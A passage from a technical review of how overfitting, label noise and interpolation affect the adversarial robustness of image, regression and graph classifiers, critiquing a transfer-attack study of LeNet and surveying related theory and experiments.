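The Carlini-Wagner attack results are central to the argument. In the normal regime, the attack's success rate was low in the early epochs and rose as the network became more accurate. Pedraza and colleagues disregard the first few epochs because the networks were still unstable. They interpret the rise as evidence that adversarial perturbations affect a network more strongly when it generalizes well. In the overfitted regime, the success rate was highest at the source checkpoint and then settled at about 50% to 60%.

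The method of counting errors does not explain this contrast. The source checkpoint classified every original image correctly, but the other checkpoints sometimes misclassified the originals, and the success rate includes those errors. They are most common early in a normal run and late in an overfitted one, so they raise the success rate where it was lowest. Removing them would make the normal curve rise more steeply and the overfitted curve fall further.

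FGSM and PGD fooled the networks throughout both regimes, so their results cannot be used to compare the two. This is probably because the attacks used a radius of 0.3, which is common for MNIST but about ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

Even the usual attack radius of 8/255 is too large to rank normally trained networks under fresh attacks. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at almost 0% at that radius for as long as they trained on clean images. Similarly, the final checkpoints in *CÆNL* (2026), a study of methods for choosing which examples to label, classified at most one of 5,000 examples correctly under attack.

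### How large the perturbations were

Pedraza and colleagues also reported the average size of the perturbations, with standard deviations.

| Dataset and attack | l2 distance, normal | l2 distance, overfitted | Largest change, normal | Largest change, overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.43 ± 0.48 | 0.49 ± 1.15 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.93 ± 0.48 | 8.64 ± 0.52 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.00 |
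| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8.10 ± 0.57 | 7.62 ± 0.45 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.00 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 ± 1.42 | 0.82 ± 2.37 | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| STL-10, FGSM | 26.41 ± 1.39 | 26.04 ± 1.47 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.00 |
| STL-10, PGD | 23.37 ± 1.17 | 23.32 ± 1.29 | 0.30 ± 0.00 | 0.30 ± 0.00 |

The Carlini-Wagner rows matter most because they come from fresh attacks on the source checkpoints and estimate how far the images were from the decision boundary. If the overfitted sources were more robust, their distances should be larger. Their average l2 distance was slightly larger on CIFAR-10 (0.49 compared with 0.43) and slightly smaller on STL-10 (0.82 compared with 0.97). Both differences are small compared with the standard deviations. Since a distance cannot be negative, a standard deviation more than twice the mean implies that a few images needed very large perturbations, so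 medians would describe the typical image better.

These figures also provide little evidence about heavy overfitting. The overfitted sources came from epochs 5 to 10, near the peak of validation accuracy, and the table has no distances for epoch 35 of the same runs. It shows only that distances were similar for a normal network at the end of training and one that had barely begun to overfit.

The l2 distances should not be compared with the l2 radii in other studies, because the researchers appear to have counted one value per pixel instead of one for each of the three colours. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3 gives an l2 distance of 16.6, whereas changing only 1,024 gives 9.6, which is closer to the FGSM distance of 8.93.

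### Scores from each checkpoint's own gradients

The three other measures do not depend on transferred examples, so they provide separate evidence. CLEVER, which estimates a lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, supports the conclusion most strongly. On STL-10, it stayed between 0.4 and 1.0 in the normal regime but climbed from 1.0 to 5.0 in the last epochs of the overfitted regime. On CIFAR-10, the overfitted scores were similar on average to the normal ones but varied more.

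There are reasons to be cautious about the rise on STL-10. CLEVER also increased during normal training, although only slightly on CIFAR-10, but Pedraza and colleagues conclude that robustness falls in that regime. The score therefore matches the results of the transferred attacks only under overfitting. The study that introduced CLEVER capped the score at 5, so values near 5 may reflect the cap if Pedraza and colleagues used the same setting. Overfitting also tends to make a network extremely confident, and Goodfellow warned that saturated units inside a network can inflate the score. A Carlini-Wagner attack on the late checkpoints would test the scores directly. If it found perturbations much shorter than the CLEVER scores, those scores could not be valid lower limits.

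Loss sensitivity, the average length of the loss gradient, was 0.6–1.4 in the normal regime and 2.0–9.0 in the overfitted one. Pedraza and colleagues take this to confirm that the network had memorized its training examples. When loss sensitivity is used to measure robustness, however, a higher value means a more fragile network, which contradicts the CLEVER scores. Confident mistakes could explain the increase, since they become more common as accuracy on new images falls. In that case, the increase would be evidence of overfitting but not of a change in robustness.

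Empirical robustness, the average relative size of successful FGSM perturbations, barely changed. It drifted down during normal training and up during overfitted training, which fits the researchers' conclusion. But drifts this small could arise because the attack fooled different images at different epochs.

### Examples from one checkpoint tested on another

Pedraza and colleagues reused adversarial examples on the assumption that they would transfer well between checkpoints, because all checkpoints in a run share an architecture and differ only in how well they generalize. If that is true, a checkpoint that resists the examples must be more robust than the source. But if transfer weakens as the weights change, a checkpoint might resist the examples only because its weights differ from the source's.

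The second possibility predicts both of the observed Carlini-Wagner curves. In a normal run the source is the last checkpoint, and early checkpoints differ from it most, so success should start low and rise towards epoch 35. In an overfitted run the source is an early checkpoint, so success should peak there and then fall as training continues. Pedraza and colleagues noted that success was highest at the source, as they expected, and that small changes in the decision boundary can make Carlini-Wagner examples fail.

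Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, provide evidence that adversarial examples transfer strongly between checkpoints a few epochs apart. They adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, made examples on the checkpoints from the three preceding epochs, and tested them on the current one. The ratio comparing the number of errors on source and target and the ratio comparing the losses were both above 0.93, higher than for networks trained from other random seeds. But they also observed that weights change drastically early in training, so perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later. Their training method carries perturbations from one epoch to the next, so it periodically discards them and starts again.

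Gupta and colleagues compared epochs over a longer stretch of training. They adversarially trained a large network, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-10 for 155 epochs. They then tested the final network on adversarial examples made from test images with the weights from earlier epochs, using ten PGD steps and a radius of 8/255. The final network had 86.8% accuracy on clean images and 48.5% on adversarial examples made with its own weights. Examples from the first epochs had so little effect that the final network treated them "more or less like natural samples". The examples became much stronger at the first cut in the learning rate, after epoch 100, when the weights began to change less. ResNet-50 gave the same result.

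This closely resembles the overfitted regime, in which later networks were also tested on examples from an early checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues' final network would have seemed nearly immune if tested only on the early examples, but fresh attacks fooled it on many of the images it could otherwise classify. Their experiment differs in that the network was much larger, training lasted more than four times as long, and adversarial training deliberately teaches a network to resist its earlier attacks. It shows that transfer between checkpoints can fail almost completely, but it doesn't show how much transfer weakened in LeNet.

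In the same study, a network's accuracy on adversarial examples could depend heavily on which network was used to generate them. A network trained first on clean images and then adversarially had 49.7% accuracy under fresh attacks. Its accuracy was 86.7% when the adversarial examples came from a normally trained copy of the network, close to its 87.9% accuracy on clean images.

For normal training, the closest evidence comes from Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, attacked it after every epoch, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the same ten other networks, all fully trained. The attacks transferred best from checkpoints between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut in the learning rate, and success declined for later checkpoints. Transfer therefore depends on more than the number of epochs separating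 two networks, since examples from a checkpoint a third of the way through training fooled the fully trained targets more often than examples from a fully trained source. Gubri and colleagues link the peak to the shape of the loss around the source's weights, which flattened abruptly after the cut and grew sharper again as training continued.

### A linear classifier that turns

A simple calculation shows how transferred attacks can make robustness appear to change when it has not. This analysis of the experimental design does not come from any of these studies.

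Suppose a linear classifier with two classes correctly classifies an image that lies 0.5 from its decision boundary. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing toward the image's side. The shortest way across is in the direction −w, and an attack of length 0.6 in that direction moves the image 0.1 past the boundary. Suppose the boundary turns during training but stays 0.5 from the image. Every checkpoint is then equally robust on this image, and a new attack of length 0.6 computed for each checkpoint always succeeds.

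Now reuse the perturbation from one checkpoint on another whose vector has turned by an angle φ. Only the part of the perturbation that points along the new vector brings the image closer to the new boundary. The signed distance that remains is

m(φ) = 0.5 − 0.6 · cos φ

and the attack succeeds only if m is negative. At 20 degrees m is −0.064, and the transferred example still works. At 45 degrees m is 0.076, and it fails. The change happens where cos φ = 0.5/0.6, at about 34 degrees.

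Suppose that a network's robustness stays constant over a run of 35 epochs, while the vector turns 3 degrees per epoch, always in the same direction. An experimenter who makes the adversarial example at epoch 35 finds that it fails up to epoch 23 and succeeds from epoch 24 onwards, as if the network had lost robustness. Another experimenter, who makes it at epoch 8 in the same run, finds that it succeeds up to epoch 19 and fails from epoch 20 onwards, as if the network had gained robustness.

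An attack of length r on an image at distance d from the boundary stops transferring when the angle exceeds arccos(d/r), so longer attacks transfer at larger angles. An attack that goes only 1% past the boundary stops transferring at about 8 degrees, whereas one 20 times as long as the distance to the boundary keeps working up to about 87 degrees. This could explain why the three attacks behaved so differently in Pedraza and colleagues' experiment. Carlini-Wagner perturbations end close to the boundary, while the FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10 were about 20 times as long. The comparison is rough, since FGSM does not move along the shortest path and a neural network's boundary is curved.

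Across many images, the attack's success rate falls gradually. The attack carries some images further past the boundary than others, so some examples stop working sooner. If the boundary then turns more slowly, or if some examples are well past it, the success rate can level off at an intermediate value such as 50% to 60%.

The angle between the adversarial directions of real networks can be large and can change quickly. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between the directions in which two networks were most vulnerable, averaged over about 100 test images. With random initial weights, the angle was nearly 90 degrees, as expected for random directions in so many dimensions. In one pair of networks, a single training step reduced it to below 40 degrees, although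 their accuracy was still 50%. BenShmuel subtracted angles above 90 degrees from 180, so a small reported angle can mean that the two directions were nearly opposite, in which case an attack on one network would help the other. These angles were also between separate networks, not checkpoints of one run. Measuring the angle between LeNet's checkpoints, without that subtraction, would show how far its adversarial directions turned.

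### The learning rate also differed

The two regimes differed in learning rate as well as in overfitting. A difference in robustness between them therefore could not be attributed to overfitting alone, even if the researchers had generated new adversarial examples for every checkpoint.

The normal and overfitted runs may follow the same course of training at different speeds. The shortcut assumes that a higher learning rate mainly speeds up training. If that is true, the 35 normal epochs may correspond to only the first few overfitted ones. The normal runs would then cover training before validation accuracy peaks, and the overfitted runs would continue past the peak. The comparison would still be useful, but it would describe early and late training rather than two kinds of training.

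A higher learning rate may also change the path training takes. BenShmuel found that with plain gradient descent, adversarial directions aligned noticeably in the first steps only when the learning rate was high, because small updates hardly changed the initial weights. By the same reasoning, LeNet's adversarial directions may have turned faster in the overfitted regime, which would make old adversarial examples fail sooner. Gubri and colleagues found that the success of transferred attacks levelled off without a peak when the learning rate was constant, but a single cut at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125 produced a similar peak each time.

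The learning rate could also affect robustness without changing the training-validation gap. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate each layer. Such networks are easy to compress, but a perturbation along a dominant direction grows as it passes through the layer, so a small change in the image can have a large effect on the output. They found that this weakness arises whether the structure comes from an explicit penalty, the architecture or the dynamics of learning, which depend partly on the learning rate.

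### An experiment that would decide

The most informative experiment would repeat both regimes, save all 35 checkpoints, and run a fresh Carlini-Wagner attack on each. It would measure the median distance to the nearest adversarial example at every epoch, using test images that the compared checkpoints all classify correctly. If overfitting makes LeNet more robust, the median should rise after validation accuracy peaks and end higher than in the normal runs. If the published contrast instead comes from the choice of source, the median should stay roughly level while old examples continue to lose their effect.

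The same attacks would also yield a full table of how well adversarial examples transfer between checkpoints. Each of the 35 checkpoints would be the source for one set of examples, which all 35 would then classify. This gives 1,225 combinations from only 35 rounds of attacks, since classifying finished images takes little compute. A smaller test would reuse the existing overfitted runs but make the examples at epoch 35 instead of epochs 5 to 10. If attack success then rose towards epoch 35, as it did in the normal runs, the earlier fall in success could not by itself be evidence of growing robustness.

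Extreme overfitting can disable attacks that use cross-entropy loss, so the attack needs a suitable loss. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting*, trained two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images for up to 30,000 epochs. Under 20 steps of PGD with a radius of 8/255, a small convolutional network kept 83.72% accuracy, compared with 88.97% on clean images, and a ResNet-18 kept 68.75%, compared with 83.85%. They call this extreme overfitting super-fitting and present it as a defence.

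Yang and colleagues' explanation points to gradient masking. In their account, the small network's scores for wrong labels had become so low that the cross-entropy gradient vanished, which left PGD without a usable gradient. This could happen without the decision boundary moving away from the images. They limit their claim to attacks based on cross-entropy, and they list AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack among those that use other losses. Carlini and Wagner's attack compares the raw scores directly, so it suits overfitted networks better. If it and PGD gave different results on the late checkpoints, masking would be the first explanation to check.

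Separating the effect of overfitting from that of the learning rate would take two more groups of runs. One would keep the normal rate and train until validation accuracy fell, which Pedraza and colleagues avoided because of the computation required. The other would use the rate of 0.0024 with data augmentation or dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, so that validation accuracy did not fall. Overfitting would be the more likely cause if robustness rose only in the first group, and the learning rate would be more likely if it rose only in the second.

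## Fitting noisy labels and interpolating the training set

Another way to overfit a network on purpose is to mislabel some training examples and train until the network reproduces the wrong labels. Fitting every training example, including any mislabelled ones, is called interpolation. Like the cat labelled "dog" in the first section, each mislabelled example that the network fits leaves nearby inputs close to a decision boundary. Clean accuracy may hardly change, because few new inputs fall on the wrong side of that boundary. Theory and experiments both support this account for noisy labels. When all the labels are correct, the effect of interpolation depends more on the model and the data.

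### Ten wrong labels on the unit interval

Suppose inputs are numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label for all of them is "cat". The training set has 1,000 points spaced 0.001 apart. Ten of them, far from one another and from the ends, are mislabelled "dog". A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training point, so it fits all 1,000 labels.

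Each training point determines the answer on an interval 0.001 wide. The share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong is therefore

10 × 0.001 = 0.01

or 1%. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.01 also succeeds on inputs that lie within 0.01 of a "dog" interval on either side:

10 × (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.21

The adversarial error is 21%.

A classifier that takes a majority vote among the three nearest training points does not fit the ten wrong labels, because two correct neighbours outnumber each one. It makes no errors on new inputs, with or without an attack. Switching to the interpolating classifier raises training accuracy from 99% to 100% and lowers accuracy on new inputs from 100% to 99%. The training-validation gap changes by only 2 points, from −1 to 1, while robust accuracy falls from 100% to 79%.

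More data makes the interpolating classifier less robust. With 10,000 points and the same 1% of wrong labels, its clean error is still 1%, but there are now 100 "dog" points. If they are evenly spread, every input lies within 0.005 of one, and the adversarial error is 100%.

### A guarantee for any classifier that fits the noise

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data perfectly and still doing well on new inputs. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, proved that under certain conditions this kind of fit always makes a classifier vulnerable to attack. Their theorem concerns a set of k small balls of radius ρ in the input space. All inputs in a ball have the same correct label. Together the balls contain at least a share c₁ of all inputs, and each contains at least c₂/k. Noise flips each training label independently with probability η. If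 the number of training examples is at least

m = (k / (η · c₂)) · log(k / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits them all has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at radius 2ρ.

The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. With that many training examples, every ball probably contains at least one mislabelled example. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move any input in the ball onto the mislabelled example, where the classifier gives the wrong answer. A hundred balls of radius 0.005 cover the unit interval, so c₁ and c₂ are both 1. With 1% noise and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an adversarial error of 100% at radius 0.01 once the training set has about 76,000 random examples.

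The guarantee doesn't depend on the type of model. Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled training points. It would have almost no clean error, but an attacker could still reach those points. A gradient-based attack would probably miss these isolated errors, so the classifier could appear robust in a test.

The theorem is much less useful for images. In a space of thousands of dimensions, small balls contain very few images, so k and the required number of examples become enormous. The theorem explains how fitting a wrong label can do harm, but experiments are needed to measure that harm at realistic sizes.

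### Label noise in image classifiers

Sanyal and colleagues first built an artificial task from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image or the other, flipped some of the labels, and trained a small network. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at an l-infinity radius of 64/255.

The result depended on whether the network could fit the wrong labels. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the examples of each digit were so similar that the network couldn't separate the mislabelled ones from the rest. Its training error stayed high, but its clean and adversarial test errors were low. At a variance of 0.5, it fitted the whole training set, and adversarial error rose more than clean error did. At 0.3, clean error stayed very low, while adversarial error rose rapidly once the network began to memorize wrong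 labels.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. With a pixel-noise variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit typically differ by far more than 64/255 at some pixel, so the attacker usually can't turn a test image into a mislabelled training image. The network must have put its decision boundary closer to the test images than fitting the wrong labels required. Sanyal and colleagues found that most adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples, but they measured this clustering in the activations before the last layer, not in the pixels.

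They repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, where they used three large networks (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19). As the share of random labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly. They attacked each network directly, so these results avoid the problem with transferred examples in Pedraza and colleagues' comparison.

Most of this evidence comes from fully trained networks, but Sanyal and colleagues also compare two points in one training run on the artificial task. By iteration 20, the network had fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted the mislabelled examples too, and there were many more adversarial examples. They conclude that early stopping can protect robustness by ending training before the network memorizes the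 noise.

Adversarial training also resists wrong labels, though in one experiment the network still fitted most of them. The experiment gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A normally trained network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had wrong labels. About a tenth of the 9,000 random labels would be correct by chance, which leaves about 8,100 wrong labels, so the adversarially trained network fitted roughly 7,100 of them.

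Adversarially trained networks also tend to misclassify unusual training examples whose labels are correct, which lowers their accuracy on similar test images. In a 2020 preprint, Sanyal and colleagues report that ResNet-50's clean training accuracy was 99.98% with normal training, 97.23% with adversarial training at an l2 radius of 0.25, and 86.03% at a radius of 1.0. Clean test accuracy was 95.25%, 92.77% and 81.62%, respectively, so the gap between training and test accuracy changed little, from 4.7 points to 4.5 and 4.4.

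Experiments with random labels may overstate how much ordinary labeling mistakes harm robustness. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the theoretical guarantee, but it also reports experiments in which naturally occurring label errors damaged robustness less than uniformly random ones. This is possibly because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images, which may already lie near a decision boundary, while a random error can put a wrong label in the middle of a group of easy images.

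Overfitting isn't always benign, even on clean inputs. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, found that a ResNet overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Their analysis suggests that label noise can do more damage when a network doesn't have many more parameters than training examples. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear models with many more parameters than training examples. They proved that when overfitting is benign, the smallest-norm weights that fit noisy data are always vulnerable to adversarial attack.

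### Interpolation without noise

Correct labels don't remove the problem entirely. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression in which each output is an exact weighted sum of d random features. With fewer training examples (n) than features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression chooses one by minimizing

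(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖²

where θ is the weight vector and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every example. Gradient descent without a penalty ends at the same vector, and stopping it early has an effect similar to a positive λ.

The attacker may change an input only in directions that leave the correct output the same. Let a be the size of the error in the learned weights along the true weight vector, and b the size of the learned weights perpendicular to it. If the true vector has length 1 and the attack has an l2 radius of ε, then

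standard risk = a² + b²

robust risk = a² + (1 + ε²) · b² + ε · b · √(8(a² + b²)/π)

Both risks are average squared errors. The attacker can exploit only b. A penalty shrinks all the weights, which raises a but lowers b. The table gives values calculated from Donhauser and colleagues' theorem in the limit of large datasets, with twice as many features as examples and ε = 0.4.

| Penalty λ | a² | b² | Standard risk | Robust risk |
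|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (interpolation) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |

A moderate penalty gives the lowest robust risk of the three, although interpolation gives the lowest standard risk. The reduction in robust risk is small here, but it grows with the number of features. With eight times as many features as examples, the interpolating model has a robust risk of 1.09, which is worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero.

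Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in classification, using adversarially trained linear models and l-infinity attacks. Once the classifier had reached 100% robust training accuracy, lowering the penalty further made it worse on both clean and attacked inputs. When they ran gradient descent without a penalty, stopping early again gave lower standard and robust risks than training to the end. They left a formal proof for early stopping to future work.

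Their explanation is that the end of training favours the classifier whose smallest margin on any training example is as large as possible. In high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular, so enlarging the margin on all of them spreads weight over many features, even though the correct rule in these experiments used only one. An l-infinity attacker can change all the features at once, and the many small weights add up to a large change in the output.

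To see whether the effect also occurs in neural networks, they trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST. They first removed every image that any of three test networks needed more than 100 epochs to fit, which should have removed most wrong labels and ambiguous digits. The best early-stopped checkpoint still had higher robust accuracy than the final one.

In another experiment with linear classifiers, adding wrong labels lowered the robust risk. Enough wrong labels prevented the classifier from interpolating the training set. A classifier with a well-chosen penalty was still more robust, and Donhauser and colleagues don't recommend adding noise. The result is consistent with the artificial MNIST task, where wrong labels did little harm as long as the network couldn't fit them.

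### Regression results from 2026

The linear results leave open whether a better interpolating method could avoid the harm. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that none can if the training outputs are noisy. They assume that inputs are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube with no empty or extremely crowded regions, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the true function has a smoothness of β, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The adversarial risk is the average squared error at the worst point within radius r of an input. For the best possible method, with n training examples, the worst case over such functions is of the order of

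r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

More data shrinks only the second term. For d = 1, β = 1, r = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the terms are 0.0001 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

A method that fits every training output to within δ has an additional term of at least the order of

average over x of E[ max over i with xᵢ within r of x of (max(|ξᵢ| − δ, 0))² ]

where ξᵢ is the noise in training output i. If δ is zero, this is the largest squared noise among the training points that the attacker can reach. In the example above there are about 20 such points, and if the noise has a variance of 1, the largest squared value among them averages more than 4. With 100,000 training examples there are about 2,000 points within reach, and the average is more than 12. Peng and Yang call this worsening the curse of sample size, and it has the same cause as the rise from 21% to 100% on the unit interval.

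Without an attacker, interpolating methods can reach the same best rate as other methods by following a smooth curve almost everywhere and adding a narrow spike at each noisy training point. New inputs rarely land on a spike, but an attacker can move them there. A looser fit lowers the spikes, and with a large enough δ the extra term no longer matters. The term also vanishes if the outputs contain no noise, so it can't explain Donhauser and colleagues' results.

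Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, add training time to this analysis. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates very wide networks. Training barely changes each weight in these networks, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between inputs. The gradients at the start of training determine those similarities.

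Hou and colleagues make similar assumptions about the inputs, allow any noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and measure the smoothness s of the true function in a Sobolev space, a broader class of functions. The best possible rate has the same form:

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

They prove that NTK networks reach this rate with ordinary training on unperturbed inputs, provided that training stops early. If training continues until the network overfits, the adversarial risk diverges, and they identify when this happens. They also examine a kernel method with a spiky kernel that interpolates the data and still converges to the true function on clean inputs, but its adversarial risk becomes infinite after a finite training time.

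This is the clearest theoretical case of training first reaching good robustness and then destroying it. But practical networks also learn new features, which the NTK approximation leaves out. The divergence is in squared error, which has no upper limit, so it doesn't predict how far a classifier's robust accuracy would fall.

### Vision transformers that interpolate and remain robust

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that interpolation can also occur with a small robust test error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an attention mechanism to set how much each patch contributes to the output. The proof covers a simplified version with one attention layer and a fixed output layer. The data are artificial and all the labels are correct. In each example, one patch contains a signal μ that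 identifies the class, and the other patches contain only Gaussian noise perpendicular to the signals.

The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the number of dimensions in a patch. It also depends on the radius τ by which the attacker can change each patch. The number of dimensions must be very large compared with the number of training examples N. Two ranges of τ lead to a robust network:

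- If τ is at most of the order of ‖μ‖/log(d_h), where d_h is the width of the attention layer, the attention mechanism learns to find the signal. This requires N · SNR² to be at least of constant order.
- If τ is larger but still at most of the order of ‖μ‖, the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. N · SNR² must then be at least of the order of 1/κ, where κ is the target training loss.

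In both ranges, adversarial training brings the robust training loss down to κ, and with high probability

robust test error ≤ exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)² )

where C is a constant. Setting τ to zero gives the bound on clean error. If the clean bound is 10⁻⁸ and the attacker's radius is half the length of the signal, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the robust bound is 10⁻².

This doesn't contradict the results on noisy labels, because the transformer has no wrong labels to fit and the attacker can't fully cancel the signal. It also doesn't contradict Donhauser and colleagues, who compared an interpolating model with a regularized one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error is small at a particular stopping time, but not that it would have been larger earlier.

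### Training paths and fitted endpoints

Only some of these results describe how a model changes during training. The others compare models after fitting, or give a bound for any model that fits the data closely enough.

| Result | Noise in labels or outputs | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues, artificial MNIST task | Yes | Iterations 20 and 160 |
| Sanyal and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Yes | Separate networks after training |
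| Donhauser and colleagues, linear theorems | No | Fitted models with different penalties |
| Donhauser and colleagues, linear classifier | No | Successive gradient descent iterations |
| Donhauser and colleagues, 1s and 3s | No | Best and final checkpoints |
| Hao and Zhang | Yes | Fitted linear models |
| Peng and Yang | Yes | All methods that fit to within δ |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | Early-stopped and overfitted stages of training |
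| Zhang and colleagues | No | One stopping time |

The evidence for a decline during training is therefore strongest for linear models and the NTK approximation. For ordinary neural networks trained with label noise, Sanyal and colleagues' comparison of two iterations also suggests a decline, but the task was very simple. A fuller test would attack every checkpoint and separately record the share of wrong labels the network had fitted by then. If memorization causes the loss of robustness, robustness should fall as that share rises.

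### Wrong labels and a high learning rate

Pedraza and colleagues overfitted LeNet by raising the learning rate, without adding wrong labels. This may affect robustness differently from label noise. To fit a wrong label, a network must place a boundary among correctly labelled neighbours, but it can fit correct labels with boundaries either close to most images or far from them. The learning rate can influence which of these solutions training reaches.

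The size of the training-validation gap doesn't distinguish these cases reliably. The overfitted LeNet had a large gap, but on the artificial MNIST task a network could memorize wrong labels and lose robustness while its clean test error stayed close to zero.

The two causes can occur together. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the original CIFAR-10 training set, and a LeNet with nearly 100% training accuracy must have fitted most of them. Fitting them should have made the network less robust, but Pedraza and colleagues concluded that overfitting made it more robust. The original errors may be too few to matter much, or the higher learning rate may have increased robustness more than the errors reduced it. Repeating both training regimes with the same set of deliberately wrong labels would help separate the two effects.

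## Standard training in which early robustness is later lost

Hou and colleagues' theory, in which training first produces good robustness and then destroys it, depends on noisy outputs. Two studies report a similar loss in ordinary training without deliberately added errors. One measured the accuracy of graph networks under attack, and the other how image networks respond to corruptions such as noise and blur. An early network may look stable because it has learned little, so the evidence must also show that it was useful.

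### Accuracy under attack on two citation graphs

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025, first presented at NeurIPS 2024) studied graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and connections, in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They used two citation graphs, in which the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations and the task is to assign each paper to a subject. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,208 citations and 7 subjects, and CiteSeer has 3,327 papers, 4,552 citations and 6 subjects.

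Their main network was a graph convolutional network with two layers. Each layer computes

Hₗ = φ( Â · Hₗ₋₁ · Wₗ )

where Hₗ₋₁ holds the nodes' features from the layer below, Â is a normalized table of the connections, Wₗ holds the weights and φ is a nonlinear function. Multiplying by Â mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change a paper's predicted subject by adding or deleting citations, without altering the paper's own features. The attack budget, which replaces the radius used for images, is the share of edges that the attacker may change. A budget of 10% on Cora allows about 520 changes.

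The study's two main attacks were a version of PGD for graphs and Mettack, which estimates how changing an edge would affect a network trained on the altered graph. For the epoch-by-epoch test, Ennadir and colleagues used attack budgets of 10%, 20% and 30%. On both datasets, clean accuracy rose to a plateau, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. They suggest stopping training at that peak, where clean accuracy is already close to its final value.

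The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper plots averages over ten runs without error bars and gives no figures for the epoch of the peak or the depth of the fall. It also doesn't specify which attack produced these curves, or whether each epoch's network faced a newly computed attack. If a graph altered to fool the final network was reused for earlier ones, the late fall could come from the attack transferring imperfectly to those earlier networks, as in the LeNet comparison. The curves don't show whether robustness would return with much longer training, as it does in some of the next section's experiments.

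### A bound that grows with every epoch

Ennadir and colleagues also derived an upper bound on vulnerability, which they define as the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause, averaged over inputs. For an ordinary network and a perturbation with an l2 norm of at most ε, the derivation has three steps:

1. A layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, as long as its nonlinear function adds no stretching. The output therefore changes by at most ε times the product of all the layers' norms.
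2. Let η be the learning rate, L a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights change, and W* the weights to which training converges. The gradient is zero at W*, so its length at any other weights W is at most L‖W − W*‖. The norm after epoch t then satisfies ‖Wₜ‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖Wₜ₋₁‖ + ηL‖W*‖.
3. The theory requires ηL to be at most 1, so the factor 1 + ηL is at most 2. Applying the inequality t times gives the bound.

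With W₀,ᵢ for the initial weights of layer i and W*,ᵢ for its final weights, the bound is

γ = ε · product over i of ( 2ᵗ · ‖W₀,ᵢ‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ · ‖W*,ᵢ‖ )

For attacks on a graph's edges, the product enters the bound twice, because altered edges affect every layer.

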